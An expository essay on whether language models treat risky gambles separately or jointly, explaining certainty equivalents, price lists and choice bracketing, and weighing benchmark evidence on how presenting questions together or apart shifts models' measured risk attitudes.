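# Whether Language Models Bracket Risky Choices Narrowly or Broadly Across a Set of Prompts

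## Risky choices, brackets and sets of prompts

A language model's attitude to risk is its tendency to favour gambles over sure amounts, or the reverse, when it has to choose between them. Researchers measure it much as economists measure it in people, with a series of small choices between a sure amount and a gamble (also called a lottery), an option whose payoffs come with stated probabilities. A chooser who faces ten gambles can treat them as ten separate bets or as one large bet with ten parts, and a gamble that looks too risky alone may be acceptable as part of the larger bet. Economists call this grouping of decisions choice bracketing. Researchers usually assume that each answer concerns only its own question, which may be wrong if the model considers the choices together.

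With a language model, the experimenter also decides how many of the questions to include in each prompt. Eleven questions can be sent as eleven unconnected prompts or as one. If the answers differ, the model may have combined the payoffs when they appeared together, but having the whole list in the prompt may also have made the arithmetic easier. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with one small example of a choice.

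### One choice and its certainty equivalent

Suppose a chooser can take either 9 tokens for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. (Tokens here are counters in a game, not the fragments of text that language models process.) *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes this gamble. Its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble because it has the higher expected value. A risk-averse chooser may prefer the sure 9 tokens, even though their expected value is one token lower.

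We cannot tell from that single answer how averse the chooser is. To measure that, we need the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble. Someone who prefers the gamble to a sure 9 has a certainty equivalent of at least 9, and someone who prefers the sure 9 has one of at most 9. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens has a premium of 2.5, the amount it will give up on average to avoid the uncertainty. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral chooser and negative for a risk-seeking one. The sign convention varies. For their dollar gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent, so negative numbers mean aversion. Risk tolerance here means how high the certainty equivalent is relative to the expected value.

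A chooser can have a low certainty equivalent without disliking risk itself. Economists usually describe a chooser by a utility function u, which gives the worth of each amount to that chooser, and assume that the chooser maximises the average of u, called expected utility. If u(x) = √x, each extra token is worth less than the one before. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, which is also the utility of a sure 5 tokens, so the certainty equivalent is 5. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person may turn down a gamble because she wants a sure thing or because she has little use for the larger prize. Their tests do not try to separate these two reasons, and the certainty equivalent reflects both.

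### The price list

To find a certainty equivalent, experimenters keep the gamble fixed and vary the sure amount. The resulting series of rows is a price list. In the stability tests of Mikaelson and colleagues the sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, which makes eleven rows. A model's answers contain some randomness, so the experimenters put each row to the model 50 times and record the share of answers that take the sure amount. They then fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the eleven shares:

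Pr(sure | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the sure amount, and the fit determines a and b. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is x = −a/b. In practice, the procedure first rescales the list to run from 0 to 1 so that it works for any unit of payoff. It also confines the estimate to the range of the list, so a model that always takes the sure amount, down to the lowest offer of 5, gets an estimate of 5 even if it would have accepted less.

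For a chooser who never wavers, the crossing falls about halfway between the last row where it gambles and the first row where it takes the sure amount:

| Chooser | Takes the sure amount from | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 8 tokens upwards | about 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Risk neutral, sure amount at the tie | 10 tokens upwards | about 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk neutral, gamble at the tie | 11 tokens upwards | about 10.5 | −0.5 |
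| Risk seeking | 13 tokens upwards | about 12.5 | −2.5 |

The two middle rows of the table both describe risk-neutral choosers. When the sure amount is 10, both options have an expected value of 10, so a risk-neutral chooser may take either. A model that always takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so it scores about 9.5 although its true certainty equivalent is 10. This is very probably why Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6's score of 9.49 as "perfect risk neutrality". In another of their experiments with the same gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which is nearly as wide as the gap between the two rows. A list with one-token steps cannot locate a sharp switch more precisely than that, so a score half a token below the expected value is not evidence of caution.

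The crossing point also doesn't measure how abruptly a model switches between options. A model that gambles on every row up to 9 and never afterwards can have the same crossing point, 9.5, as one that switches gradually over several rows. Mikaelson and colleagues find that most current frontier models switch abruptly.

### Narrow and broad bracketing

A price list is a set of choices, and a full measurement of risk attitude may contain hundreds. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999), a review of research on many kinds of decision, is the source of the term "bracketing" for how a person groups choices. A person brackets broadly when she assesses the consequences of all her choices together, and narrowly when she makes each choice in isolation. Read and colleagues argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better results by the person's own standards, because it lets her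 take all the consequences into account, and that people often fail to bracket broadly when they could.

For choices whose payoffs add up, the economists Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, give the two ideas an exact form. Applied to gambles and expected utility, with x₁, x₂ and so on for the payoffs of the separate choices, it comes to this:

- A narrow bracketer makes each choice k so as to maximise the expected value of u(xₖ), as if xₖ were the only payoff.
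- A broad bracketer makes all the choices so as to maximise the expected value of u(x₁ + x₂ + …), the utility of the total.

A narrow and a broad bracketer can choose differently even with the same utility function. For example, the chooser with u(x) = √x might face two identical choices, each between a sure 6 tokens and an independent 50% chance of 20, with both payoffs counting. A narrow bracketer compares √6, about 2.45, with the gamble's expected utility of 2.24 and takes the sure amount both times. A broad bracketer compares totals. Two sure amounts make 12 tokens, with a utility of 3.46. One sure amount and one gamble make 6 or 26 tokens with equal chances, for an expected utility of 3.77. Two gambles make 0, 20 or 40 tokens with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, for an expected utility of 3.82. The broad bracketer therefore gambles twice, because the chance of ending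 with nothing is a quarter with two gambles, compared with a half for a single gamble considered alone.

Ellis and Freeman also consider an intermediate case, the partial-narrow bracketer, who gives weight α to the utility of the present payoff alone and 1 − α to the utility of the total, so that α = 1 is narrow bracketing and α = 0 is broad. They stress that an observer sees only the choices, which the bracket and the utility function jointly produce. In the example, a risk-neutral narrow bracketer would also gamble twice, so two gambles alone do not identify a broad bracketer.

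### Seeing, adding and evaluating together

Answering several questions "together" can mean that the model saw the questions together, that their payoffs added up, or that the model evaluated the payoffs together by looking at the distribution of the total. Only the last is broad bracketing. The layout of the prompts determines what the model sees, and the payment rule determines whether payoffs add up. The experimenter controls both, but has to infer how the model evaluates the payoffs.

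One of the two relevant payment rules is pay-all, under which the experimenter plays out every choice and the chooser receives the sum of the payoffs. A win on one question can then offset a loss on another, so a broad bracketer has a reason to consider the choices together.

Under random payment, also called the random incentive mechanism, the experimenter draws one choice at random at the end and pays only that one, so payoffs from different questions are never added together. Economists call it isolation when a chooser answers each question as if it were the only one. Isolation is reasonable under conditions set out in the theory.

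Isolation and narrow bracketing can produce identical answers. But a narrow bracketer ignores a sum that it will receive, whereas under random payment only one decision is paid, so there is no sum to ignore. Ellis and Freeman combine summed and random payment in one experiment. Each decision has several parts whose payoffs add up, but at the end they draw one decision and pay only that one, so payoffs don't add across decisions.

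Seeing choices together, adding their payoffs and evaluating them jointly do not always occur together. The narrow bracketer with two choices above may read both on the same page, know that both will count, and still evaluate each alone. A chooser under random payment may read a whole price list at once and change its answers for reasons unrelated to totals. On a list from 5 to 15, the middle row is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value, so a chooser that switches near the middle will look risk neutral even if it has not weighed the options.

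Payoffs can also add up when the chooser sees only one question. One prompt variant used by Mikaelson and colleagues includes the sentence "The Tokens are real and will be tallied across rounds." This indicates that other payoffs exist and will count, but not what they are. The basic prompt for the same gamble describes a choice game in which the model must choose one option, but it includes no payment rule. The model must therefore make an assumption about whether other payoffs add to this one.

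### Three ways of putting a set of questions to a model

A model's answer depends on its training and its context, the text it receives before and while it writes the answer. An experimenter can therefore control fairly exactly what information about the other questions is available to the model, which is harder with a person who remembers the previous one.

Under separate presentation, each question is sent to the model in its own request, with no memory of earlier requests. Mikaelson and colleagues normally use this method. They want to keep the range of sure amounts from serving as a reference point, so each prompt should contain one row and no hint of other rows or future rounds. The model cannot adjust its answer to its other answers because it doesn't know them, but it may still make assumptions about them. In a test about a pension fund, Claude Opus 5 chose the safer fund partly, it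 said, because many independent repetitions would favour the higher expected return, but a single ten-year draw offered no such averaging. This stated reason concerns bracketing even though the model saw only one question, but it may not have produced the choice.

Separate calls do not guarantee that the questions are isolated either, because a prompt's wording can reveal that there are others. The template that Mikaelson and colleagues print for their dollar gambles refers to "a set of sure options" and states that the model will compare the gamble with each of them, but it includes only one sure amount. The model is therefore told that there are other sure options, but not what they are.

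Under joint presentation, all the questions appear in one prompt and the model answers them in one reply. Every gamble and sure amount is in the context before the first answer. Earlier answers can also affect later ones, because a language model generates its reply piece by piece and each piece depends on the text before it. By the eleventh row of a price list, the context contains ten earlier answers, and the model may simply stay consistent with them. The presentation effect is the difference in certainty equivalent between joint and separate presentation. Mikaelson and colleagues find one in early OpenAI models, which were closer to risk neutral under joint presentation. Because joint presentation changes several things at once, such an effect does not by itself show that a model combined payoffs across questions.

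In a running conversation, the questions arrive one at a time, and the earlier questions and answers stay in the context. At the first question, the model has the same information as in a separate call, provided that nothing announces further rounds. By the last question, it has nearly everything that a joint prompt would have contained. If the experimenter reveals the outcome of each gamble along the way, the context also includes the model's winnings so far, which may lead it to take more or less risk. Reacting to past outcomes in this way is different from considering several unresolved gambles together.

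Mikaelson and colleagues compare joint with separate presentation, but their comparison does not include a running conversation. The closest they come is a group of variants that add a sentence about the past to a separate prompt, for example that the model chose the uncertain option last time and it worked out well. Such a sentence makes a claim about one earlier choice but omits the earlier question, the amounts at stake and any running total, so it gives a broad bracketer little to combine.

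## What happens when a model sees the questions one at a time or all together

Mikaelson and colleagues compared joint and separate presentation directly in their tests of stability. They call a model stable if its answers stay the same when the experimenter changes a detail that should not matter to a genuine attitude to risk. One such detail was whether the model was shown all eleven sure amounts in a single context or each in a separate context.

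### The same price list in one context or in eleven

The questions came from the eleven-row token price list described above. The researchers asked for the answer as a multiple-choice letter, as JSON (a structured data format) or in free form. They also varied whether the sure amount or the gamble came first, whether the model saw the rows together or separately, and whether they asked it to explain its thinking before answering or to answer at once. Finally, they rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its content and in 31 ways that added a sentence, such as a remark that a financial advisor will review the answer.

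Fifteen OpenAI models, spanning five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 and three sizes (nano, mini and full), took the first round of tests, which covered only the four basic variations. These models could reason only within the reply itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then took a second round, which included the rewritten prompts. In this round the researchers kept each provider's default setting and dropped the comparison between reasoned and immediate answers, because several of these models do not let users switch reasoning off. A frontier model may therefore have been able to work out the expected value under either presentation, unlike an older model that had to answer at once.

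For each variation, the researchers fitted a certainty equivalent under every condition and reported the largest difference between any two. Presentation has only two conditions, so its score is the absolute value of the presentation effect, which is the difference between the joint and separate certainty equivalents. The researchers also estimated how much the certainty equivalent varies between runs of the same prompt, as a standard deviation in tokens.

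Mikaelson and colleagues print the separate prompt in full but do not give the wording of the joint one. They say that the four basic variations leave the prompt text fixed, but this cannot be strictly true of presentation, because the printed prompt has room for only one sure amount and one answer, and a joint prompt has to show eleven amounts and ask for eleven answers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the rows ran up from 5, down from 15 or in random order, or whether the prompt mentioned payment for one row or for all of them, both of which affect what the comparison can show.

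The joint condition also raises a statistical problem. To estimate run-to-run variation, the researchers simulate new answers for each row independently of the other rows. This suits separate calls, but the eleven answers in a joint reply come from one piece of text and will tend to be correlated. Suppose half the joint replies take the sure amount from 8 tokens upwards and the other half from 12 upwards. The share of sure answers is then 50% on the rows for 8, 9, 10 and 11. Each reply takes the sure amount on either all four of these rows or none of them, so the number of sure answers has a standard deviation of two rows. A simulation that treats the four rows as independent gives a standard deviation of only one. If the researchers applied the same simulation to joint replies, they probably underestimated how much those replies vary between runs.

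### Older and newer models

The early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality both when they saw the rows together and when they wrote out their reasoning first. The full-size models also moved towards risk neutrality overall across generations, with average certainty equivalents of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 thus behaved as if it would give up nearly a quarter of the gamble's expected value to avoid the uncertainty, while GPT-5.6 showed no risk aversion that this list can detect.

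The smaller models did not show the steady trend of the full-size models. GPT-4 nano scored 8.97, and its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 7.06, which is further from neutrality. The mini models rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues call the latter score risk seeking, although a risk-neutral model that gambles at the tie would score even higher. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the risk-neutral score.

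Stability mostly improved over the same generations, with some exceptions among the nano and mini models that the researchers cannot explain. The two trends are not independent. If a model's certainty equivalent is close to the expected value of 9.5 in every condition, the differences between conditions, including the presentation effect, must be small. Whatever brought the models to the expected value is therefore enough to explain why the effect shrank.

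The table shows the results for the four frontier models, in tokens. Each row after the first gives the largest shift in the certainty equivalent. For the two kinds of rewritten prompt, the figures cover only the 80% of variants that differed least.

| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of the same prompt | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
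| Joint or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

Higher numbers mean more variation and so less stability. The accompanying text describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", which must be a mistake, because its numbers are the highest in every row. Its presentation effect of 1.459 tokens is the largest entry in the table, while the effect for the other three models is zero.

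Chance does not explain the effect of 1.459 for Opus 5. A standard deviation of 0.312 per run gives a standard error of about 0.04 over 50 repetitions, and the effect is more than twenty times the standard error of a difference between two such estimates. It would remain clear even if joint replies were several times noisier than the simulation assumed. Wording is a more serious worry, because Opus 5 shifted by up to 0.86 tokens when the researchers rephrased the prompt without changing its content, and a joint prompt must be phrased differently from a separate one. Wording may therefore account for part of the effect, but probably not all of it, since the effect is larger than the widest gap among four-fifths of the rewordings.

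The direction of the effect is also missing. In another experiment with the same gamble, Opus 5 saw one row at a time and had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens when it decided for itself. If it scored similarly in the stability test when it saw the rows separately, its score when it saw them together was either about 7.6 or about 10.6. The lower score would make Opus 5 roughly as cautious as GPT-4.1, and the higher one would make it very slightly risk-seeking. The early GPT models moved towards risk neutrality under joint presentation, but that is weak evidence about Opus 5, which comes from another developer and differs from the other models in most of these tests.

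The list has one-token steps, so a zero means only that any shift was too small to move the model to another row. A zero also doesn't show that the model considers each question separately, because a risk-neutral chooser gives the same answers whether or not it adds up the payoffs.

### Does joint presentation make the expected value easier to compute?

Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a model calculates the gamble's expected value. If a model works out that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and compares this with the sure amount, its certainty equivalent will equal the expected value in any format. The format can sway a model that relies on something more like a judgement. On their account, separate presentation and immediate answers make the calculation harder, while joint presentation and written reasoning make it easier. Early models needed this help, but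 later ones compute the expected value in any format.

It is fairly clear why written reasoning helps. Once the model has written that half of 20 is 10, it can easily compare 10 with the sure amount. It is less clear why showing all eleven rows together helps. The gamble is the same in every row, so the model has to halve 20 only once, but the same is true in each separate prompt. The longer text may give the model more steps in which to do the calculation, or the column of rising sure amounts may make it more obvious that the task is to compare quantities. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

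If joint presentation helps only because it makes the calculation easier, it should make little difference to a model that has already written the calculation out. The presentation effect in the early models should then be large for immediate answers and close to zero for reasoned ones. The researchers varied both presentation and reasoning, so they could check this, but they report each effect separately, averaged over the other factors.

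Their other evidence is mixed. In a separate analysis, they examined what models wrote when choosing the option with the lower expected value, mostly in more realistic scenarios. Nearly all the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. Miscalculation accounted for no more than 5% of these choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Most of the older models, then, calculated the expected value correctly but didn't follow it. GPT-4o, the one older OpenAI model in that analysis, stated it in only 52% of such replies, so difficulty with the calculation may explain the GPT line's choices better than those of the other models. The comparison is limited because a realistic scenario gives a model reasons to depart from the expected value that a bare token gamble doesn't.

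Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from this analysis that newer models are more consistent because they act on the expected value, which older models could already compute. This is in tension with the claim that joint presentation restored an ability, although their account of stability also allows for a change in inclination. Price lists are common in economics, and a model that sees the whole list may recognise an exercise in which the expected answer is to compare averages. This is speculation, but it would produce the same shift even if the arithmetic were just as hard.

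Telling a model a gamble's expected value is not enough to make it risk neutral. The prompt for the dollar gambles states the expected value, and several frontier models still value the gambles below it as the stakes rise.

Claude Opus 5's results are the hardest to reconcile with the calculation account. In its published replies, the model works out expected values fluently and then weighs them against other considerations. Its shift of 1.459 tokens is unlikely to have arisen because it found halving 20 difficult in one format and easy in the other.

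Some outside evidence supports the explanation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models choices between two options and found that the models fell into two groups. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning chose much as an expected-value maximiser would, and the order of the options barely affected their choices. Conversational models followed expected value far less closely and were strongly affected by the order. The contrast also appeared between versions of the same open model, such as the conversational and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of it.

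Ge and colleagues also made the calculation harder in some prompts by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to infer how good each option was. As the calculation account predicts, choices moved away from the expected value in all the frontier models, moderately for most of the reasoning models and sharply for the conversational ones.

In the same study, models were typically closest to the expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence justification, and further from it when the prompt asked for a mathematical one. If room to calculate were all that mattered, the mathematical request should have done at least as well. The study used only three basic pairs of options, with ten queries for each condition, so it is better evidence for the broad contrast between the two groups than for fine differences between prompts.

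### The range of the list, the order of the rows and earlier answers

Mikaelson and colleagues present rows one at a time elsewhere because they worry that the range of sure amounts may serve as a reference. The same worry applies to their joint condition, where the middle of the list equals the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens. If an early model has a certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens when it sees the rows separately, that value would rise towards 10 in the joint condition whether the list helped the model calculate or the model just drifted to the middle of any list it saw. The researchers do not discuss this second possibility when they explain the presentation effect.

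Joint presentation also makes inconsistency visible. In separate calls, a model may choose a sure 8 tokens over a gamble but choose the same gamble over a sure 9. In a joint reply, the two answers would appear together, and the model can avoid the conflict by switching only once between the gamble and the sure amount. This can make the choice curve steeper and also move the certainty equivalent.

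A model might choose by expected value in 60% of separate calls and take the sure option regardless of the amount in the other 40%. It would then take the sure amount 40% of the time on the rows from 5 to 9, and always from 10 upwards (if it also takes the sure amount at the tie). The raw shares cross 50% between 9 and 10, but the researchers fit a smooth curve to all eleven shares, and the high shares on the low rows pull its crossing point down to about 7.3. That would look like strong risk aversion. If the same model saw the list as a whole and switched once, between 9 and 10, it would score about 9.5 and look neutral. An indiscriminate lean towards the sure option in separate calls would be enough to produce this difference, without any change in the model's attitude to risk or skill at arithmetic. If newer models have less of this lean, they would become more stable and more risk neutral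 at the same time. To tell whether the early GPT models answered this way, we would need to see the shape of their choice curves, which the averages do not show.

Earlier answers in the same reply may also affect later ones. Suppose a model would switch at 7.5 tokens in separate calls, but in a joint reply it tends to repeat its last answer and switches two rows late. If the sure amounts rise from 5, the model starts by choosing the gamble, and the late switch gives a certainty equivalent of 9.5. If they fall from 15, it starts by choosing the sure amount, and the late switch gives 5.5. An experimenter who used only the rising list would conclude that joint presentation makes the model risk neutral. The falling list would seem to show that it makes the model more risk averse, and averaging the two results would return the original 7.5. The researchers varied the order of the two options within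 a row, which is different from varying the order of the rows.

Finally, the model may have combined the payoffs. The chooser with u(x) = √x from the introduction has a certainty equivalent of 5 tokens for this gamble when it considers the gamble alone. Suppose it faces all eleven rows, every row is paid, and the gambles are independent. If it brackets broadly, it does best by gambling on the rows from 5 to 9 and taking the sure amount from 10 upwards, because the wins and losses of several gambles partly cancel out and the sure amounts guarantee a minimum total. Its score would then be about 9.5. So broad bracketing would also shift a risk-averse chooser from caution to neutrality under joint presentation. However, the printed separate prompt does not say that payoffs add up, and the joint wording is unknown, so a model would have had to assume that they do.

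These accounts make different predictions when the list changes. The table below shows where the joint certainty equivalent should move under each account for a model with a separate certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens. The midpoint of the list from 2 to 12 is 7, while the gamble is still worth 10 on average.

| What joint presentation does | List from 5 up to 15 | List from 15 down to 5 | List from 2 up to 12 |
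|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the expected value easier to compute | Towards 10 | Towards 10 | Towards 10 |
| Draws the switch to the middle of the list | Towards 10 | Towards 10 | Towards 7 |
| Leads the model to repeat earlier answers | Up | Down | Up |
| Leads a risk-averse model to combine payoffs | Towards 10 | Towards 10 | Towards 10 |

Mikaelson and colleagues report the comparison for only one range, with the expected value exactly in the middle, so their result is compatible with every row of the table, though repeated answers would fit only if the list rose from 5. A shifted list and a reversed list would separate calculation from the pull of the range and from repetition. They would not separate calculation from combined payoffs, because both lead to the expected value. Easier calculation therefore remains a reasonable but unproven explanation for the early GPT models.

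### Context effects without any payoffs to combine

A model's choice can also depend on the rest of the prompt when there is nothing to add up. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this with twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering. Each prompt offered a choice between financial portfolios, described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return may vary), and the model had to reply with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. The probabilities showed which option a model preferred and how strongly.

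In one test, both options were the same portfolio. A model that ignores position should choose each letter half the time, which scores 1, while a model that always gives the same letter scores 0. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and Gemma 2 scored 0.797, but most of the others scored near 0, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the options are identical. It can matter when they are only close in value, as on the rows of a price list around the certainty equivalent. Swapping the options and averaging can largely remove the bias, and Buchanan and Foster do this, as do Mikaelson and colleagues.

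The other test bears more directly on joint presentation. The researchers took a choice between two portfolios and added a third that was worse than both, with a lower return and a higher risk. The third portfolio gives no reason to change one's preference between the first two, but adding it changed the odds of choosing one over the other in all twelve models. The score is again 1 if the odds stay the same, and it falls towards 0 as they change more. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4, with both Claude models at about 0.5 and GPT-4o at 0.301.

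The extra option affected the model's preference even though the model could pick only one portfolio and so had no total to consider. An extra row in a price list differs somewhat from an extra option, since the model must answer each row separately. But given this result, we can't safely infer that a model has combined payoffs just because presentation affects its choices.

Position bias and sensitivity to the third option are only weakly correlated (about 0.24) across the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table. They suggest that the two weaknesses are related because some models with a severe position bias also react strongly to the third option. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the worst possible score for position and one of the better scores for the third option (0.802), while Gemma 2 does well on position and badly on the third option (0.327).

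A change in the odds doesn't always change the choice. If a model prefers one portfolio by 20 to 1 and the odds triple, its probability of choosing that portfolio rises from 95% to 98%, a barely noticeable change. If it prefers the portfolio by 3 to 2 and the odds fall to a third of that, the probability drops from 60% to 33% and the usual choice reverses. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings are fairly stable and change only when the models are nearly indifferent.

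A certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model is indifferent, so a price list is exposed to this kind of shift. In the curve from the introduction, the certainty equivalent is −a/b, where b is how steeply the share of sure choices rises with the sure amount. If a change of context adds a fixed d to a, the certainty equivalent moves by d/b tokens. A d of about 1.1 triples the odds. With b = 1, a gradual curve, that moves the certainty equivalent by 1.1 tokens. With b = 5, where the model goes from almost never to almost always taking the sure amount within two tokens, it moves by about 0.2, which a list with one-token steps may not detect. The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 could therefore mean that the other rows had no influence, or that they had some influence but the models switched too abruptly for the list to show it.

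The portfolio results also bear on the calculation account, because they suggest that models can be cautious in an immediate answer for reasons other than failing to compute the expected value. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return, so a risk-neutral model had only to pick the larger number. All twelve models were still risk averse, by amounts that differed nearly fourfold. The stated standard deviation and the mention of an annual financial portfolio may both encourage caution. Qwen3-8B was one of these risk-averse models, but it scored 9.50, the score for risk neutrality, when deciding for itself in the token gamble of Mikaelson and colleagues.

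Most of these measurements come from questions asked one at a time. Buchanan and Foster sent every query in an isolated session so that one prompt could not contaminate another. Ge and colleagues put one pair of options in each prompt and repeated the identical prompt ten times. These designs prevent carry-over between questions, so they cannot measure how large it is. A researcher who puts many questions into one prompt to save on calls cannot assume that the published certainty equivalents still apply. For Claude Opus 5, the certainty equivalent of a gamble worth 10 tokens differed by nearly 1.5 tokens between questions asked separately and together.

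## When choices can reveal whether payoffs were combined

A presentation effect alone is poor evidence that a model combined payoffs. Better evidence would have to come from choices that a broad and a narrow bracketer make differently. These are harder to find than one might expect, because we observe only the choice and have to infer both the bracket and the preference from it.

Ellis and Freeman, drawing on an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin, point out that turning down a small gamble with a positive expected value indicates only slight risk aversion in a narrow bracketer but extreme risk aversion in a broad one, because the gamble hardly changes a broad bracketer's total wealth. Any estimate of risk tolerance therefore depends on an assumption about the bracket, which is usually unstated. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, notes that almost no experiments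 on risk count subjects' show-up fee, although subjects take that money home along with their winnings.

### Two rules and two bets

The introduction gave the two rules for choosers who maximise expected utility. A more general version uses a function U that assigns a number to any gamble, with higher numbers for better gambles. If X is the payoff from one choice and Y the payoff from another:

- A narrow bracketer picks X to maximise U(X) and, separately, picks Y to maximise U(Y).
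- A broad bracketer picks X and Y together to maximise U(X + Y).

Suppose a chooser gives losses 2.5 times the weight of gains, a trait that economists call loss aversion. It can accept or refuse a bet that pays $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. One such bet is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so the chooser refuses it. Now it gets the same offer twice, with a separate coin toss for each bet. Accepting both gives a total of +$400, +$100 or −$200, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which is worth

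¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 25.

Each bet's possible gain is larger than its possible loss, so the chance of an overall loss is one half with one bet but one quarter with two. A broad bracketer, who considers the bets together, therefore accepts both, while a narrow bracketer, who considers each bet alone, refuses both.

We can't always determine from the two answers alone whether someone brackets narrowly or broadly. If losses count λ times as much as gains, one bet is worth 100 − 50λ and the pair is worth 150 − 50λ. A narrow bracketer accepts both bets when λ is below 2, and a broad bracketer accepts both when λ is below 3. Someone who refuses both could be a narrow bracketer with λ = 2.5 or a broad bracketer with λ = 3.5.

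Two further questions would settle this, one offering one bet alone and the other offering the combined gamble (+$400, +$100 or −$200) as a single option. A chooser who refuses the lone bet must have λ above 2, and one who accepts the combined gamble must have λ below 3. If the same chooser refuses both bets when they are offered as two separate choices, it isn't bracketing broadly. This reasoning assumes that λ stays the same across questions, but a change of wording could alter it.

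### Choosers for whom the bracket makes no difference

For some preferences, no set of questions can show whether the chooser combined payoffs. Expected values add up, so a risk-neutral chooser maximizes the total by picking the option with the highest expected value in each choice, whether or not they bracket narrowly.

Some risk-averse choosers also answer alike under either bracket, provided that the gambles are independent. They have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the premium they would give up to avoid a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. Their utility function is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion, and the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

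CE(X) = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aX)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. If X and Y are independent, the average of e^(−a(X+Y)) is the product of the two separate averages. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y). Again the best total consists of the separately best options.

Independence between the two bets is essential here. The table gives three choosers' certainty equivalents, in dollars, for one bet and for both bets together. In the last two columns, a single coin toss decides both bets, which win on the same side of the coin in one column and on opposite sides in the other.

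| Chooser | One bet | Both, separate tosses | Both, one toss, same side | Both, one toss, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, a = 0.01 | −35.5 | −71.1 | −130.9 | 100 |
| Losses count 2.5 times | −10 | 25 | −20 | 100 |

If the two bets win on opposite sides of the same coin toss, one always wins when the other loses, and together they pay a certain $100. A narrow bracketer with constant absolute risk aversion refuses both because each alone is worth −$35.5, while a broad bracketer takes the $100. If the bets were on separate tosses, the two bracketers would make the same choices.

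The reverse is true of a loss-averse chooser. Its choices can reveal whether it combined the payoffs when the bets depend on separate coin tosses, but not when both bets win on the same side of one coin. Those two bets amount to a single bet of twice the size, and doubling the stakes only doubles this chooser's dislike of the bet, so it refuses them whether or not it combines them. Which gambles are informative therefore depends on the chooser's preferences, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

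Risk neutrality is the only attitude to money gambles under which narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices, however the gambles are correlated. A sure $100 can be divided into ten tickets, each paying $100 on a different one of ten equally likely outcomes. All the tickets carry the same risk, so each has the same certainty equivalent. If certainty equivalents always add up, the ten must total $100, so each ticket is worth $10, its expected value. Any gamble with round-number probabilities is a bundle of tickets like these, so the argument extends to gambles in general.

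### The identification theorem

These cases are instances of a general result. Bracketing is unidentified for a given preference if the narrow and broad rules lead to the same options in every possible pair of choices. Under some continuity assumptions, this happens exactly when the preference is additive, which means the money value of any two things together equals the sum of their separate money values. For gambles over money, the money value is the certainty equivalent.

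One half of the proof repeats the reasoning above. If CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y), the options with the highest CE(X) and the highest CE(Y) also give the highest CE(X + Y), so both rules pick the same options.

For the other half, suppose CE(A + B) is greater than CE(A) + CE(B) for some gambles A and B. The chooser picks either A or a sure amount slightly above CE(A), and also either B or a sure amount slightly above CE(B), where the two sure amounts total less than CE(A + B). A narrow bracketer takes both sure amounts, but a broad bracketer doesn't, because taking both gambles is better. If CE(A + B) is instead less than CE(A) + CE(B), the sure amounts can be set slightly below CE(A) and CE(B) so that they total more than CE(A + B). A narrow bracketer then takes both gambles, but a broad bracketer doesn't.

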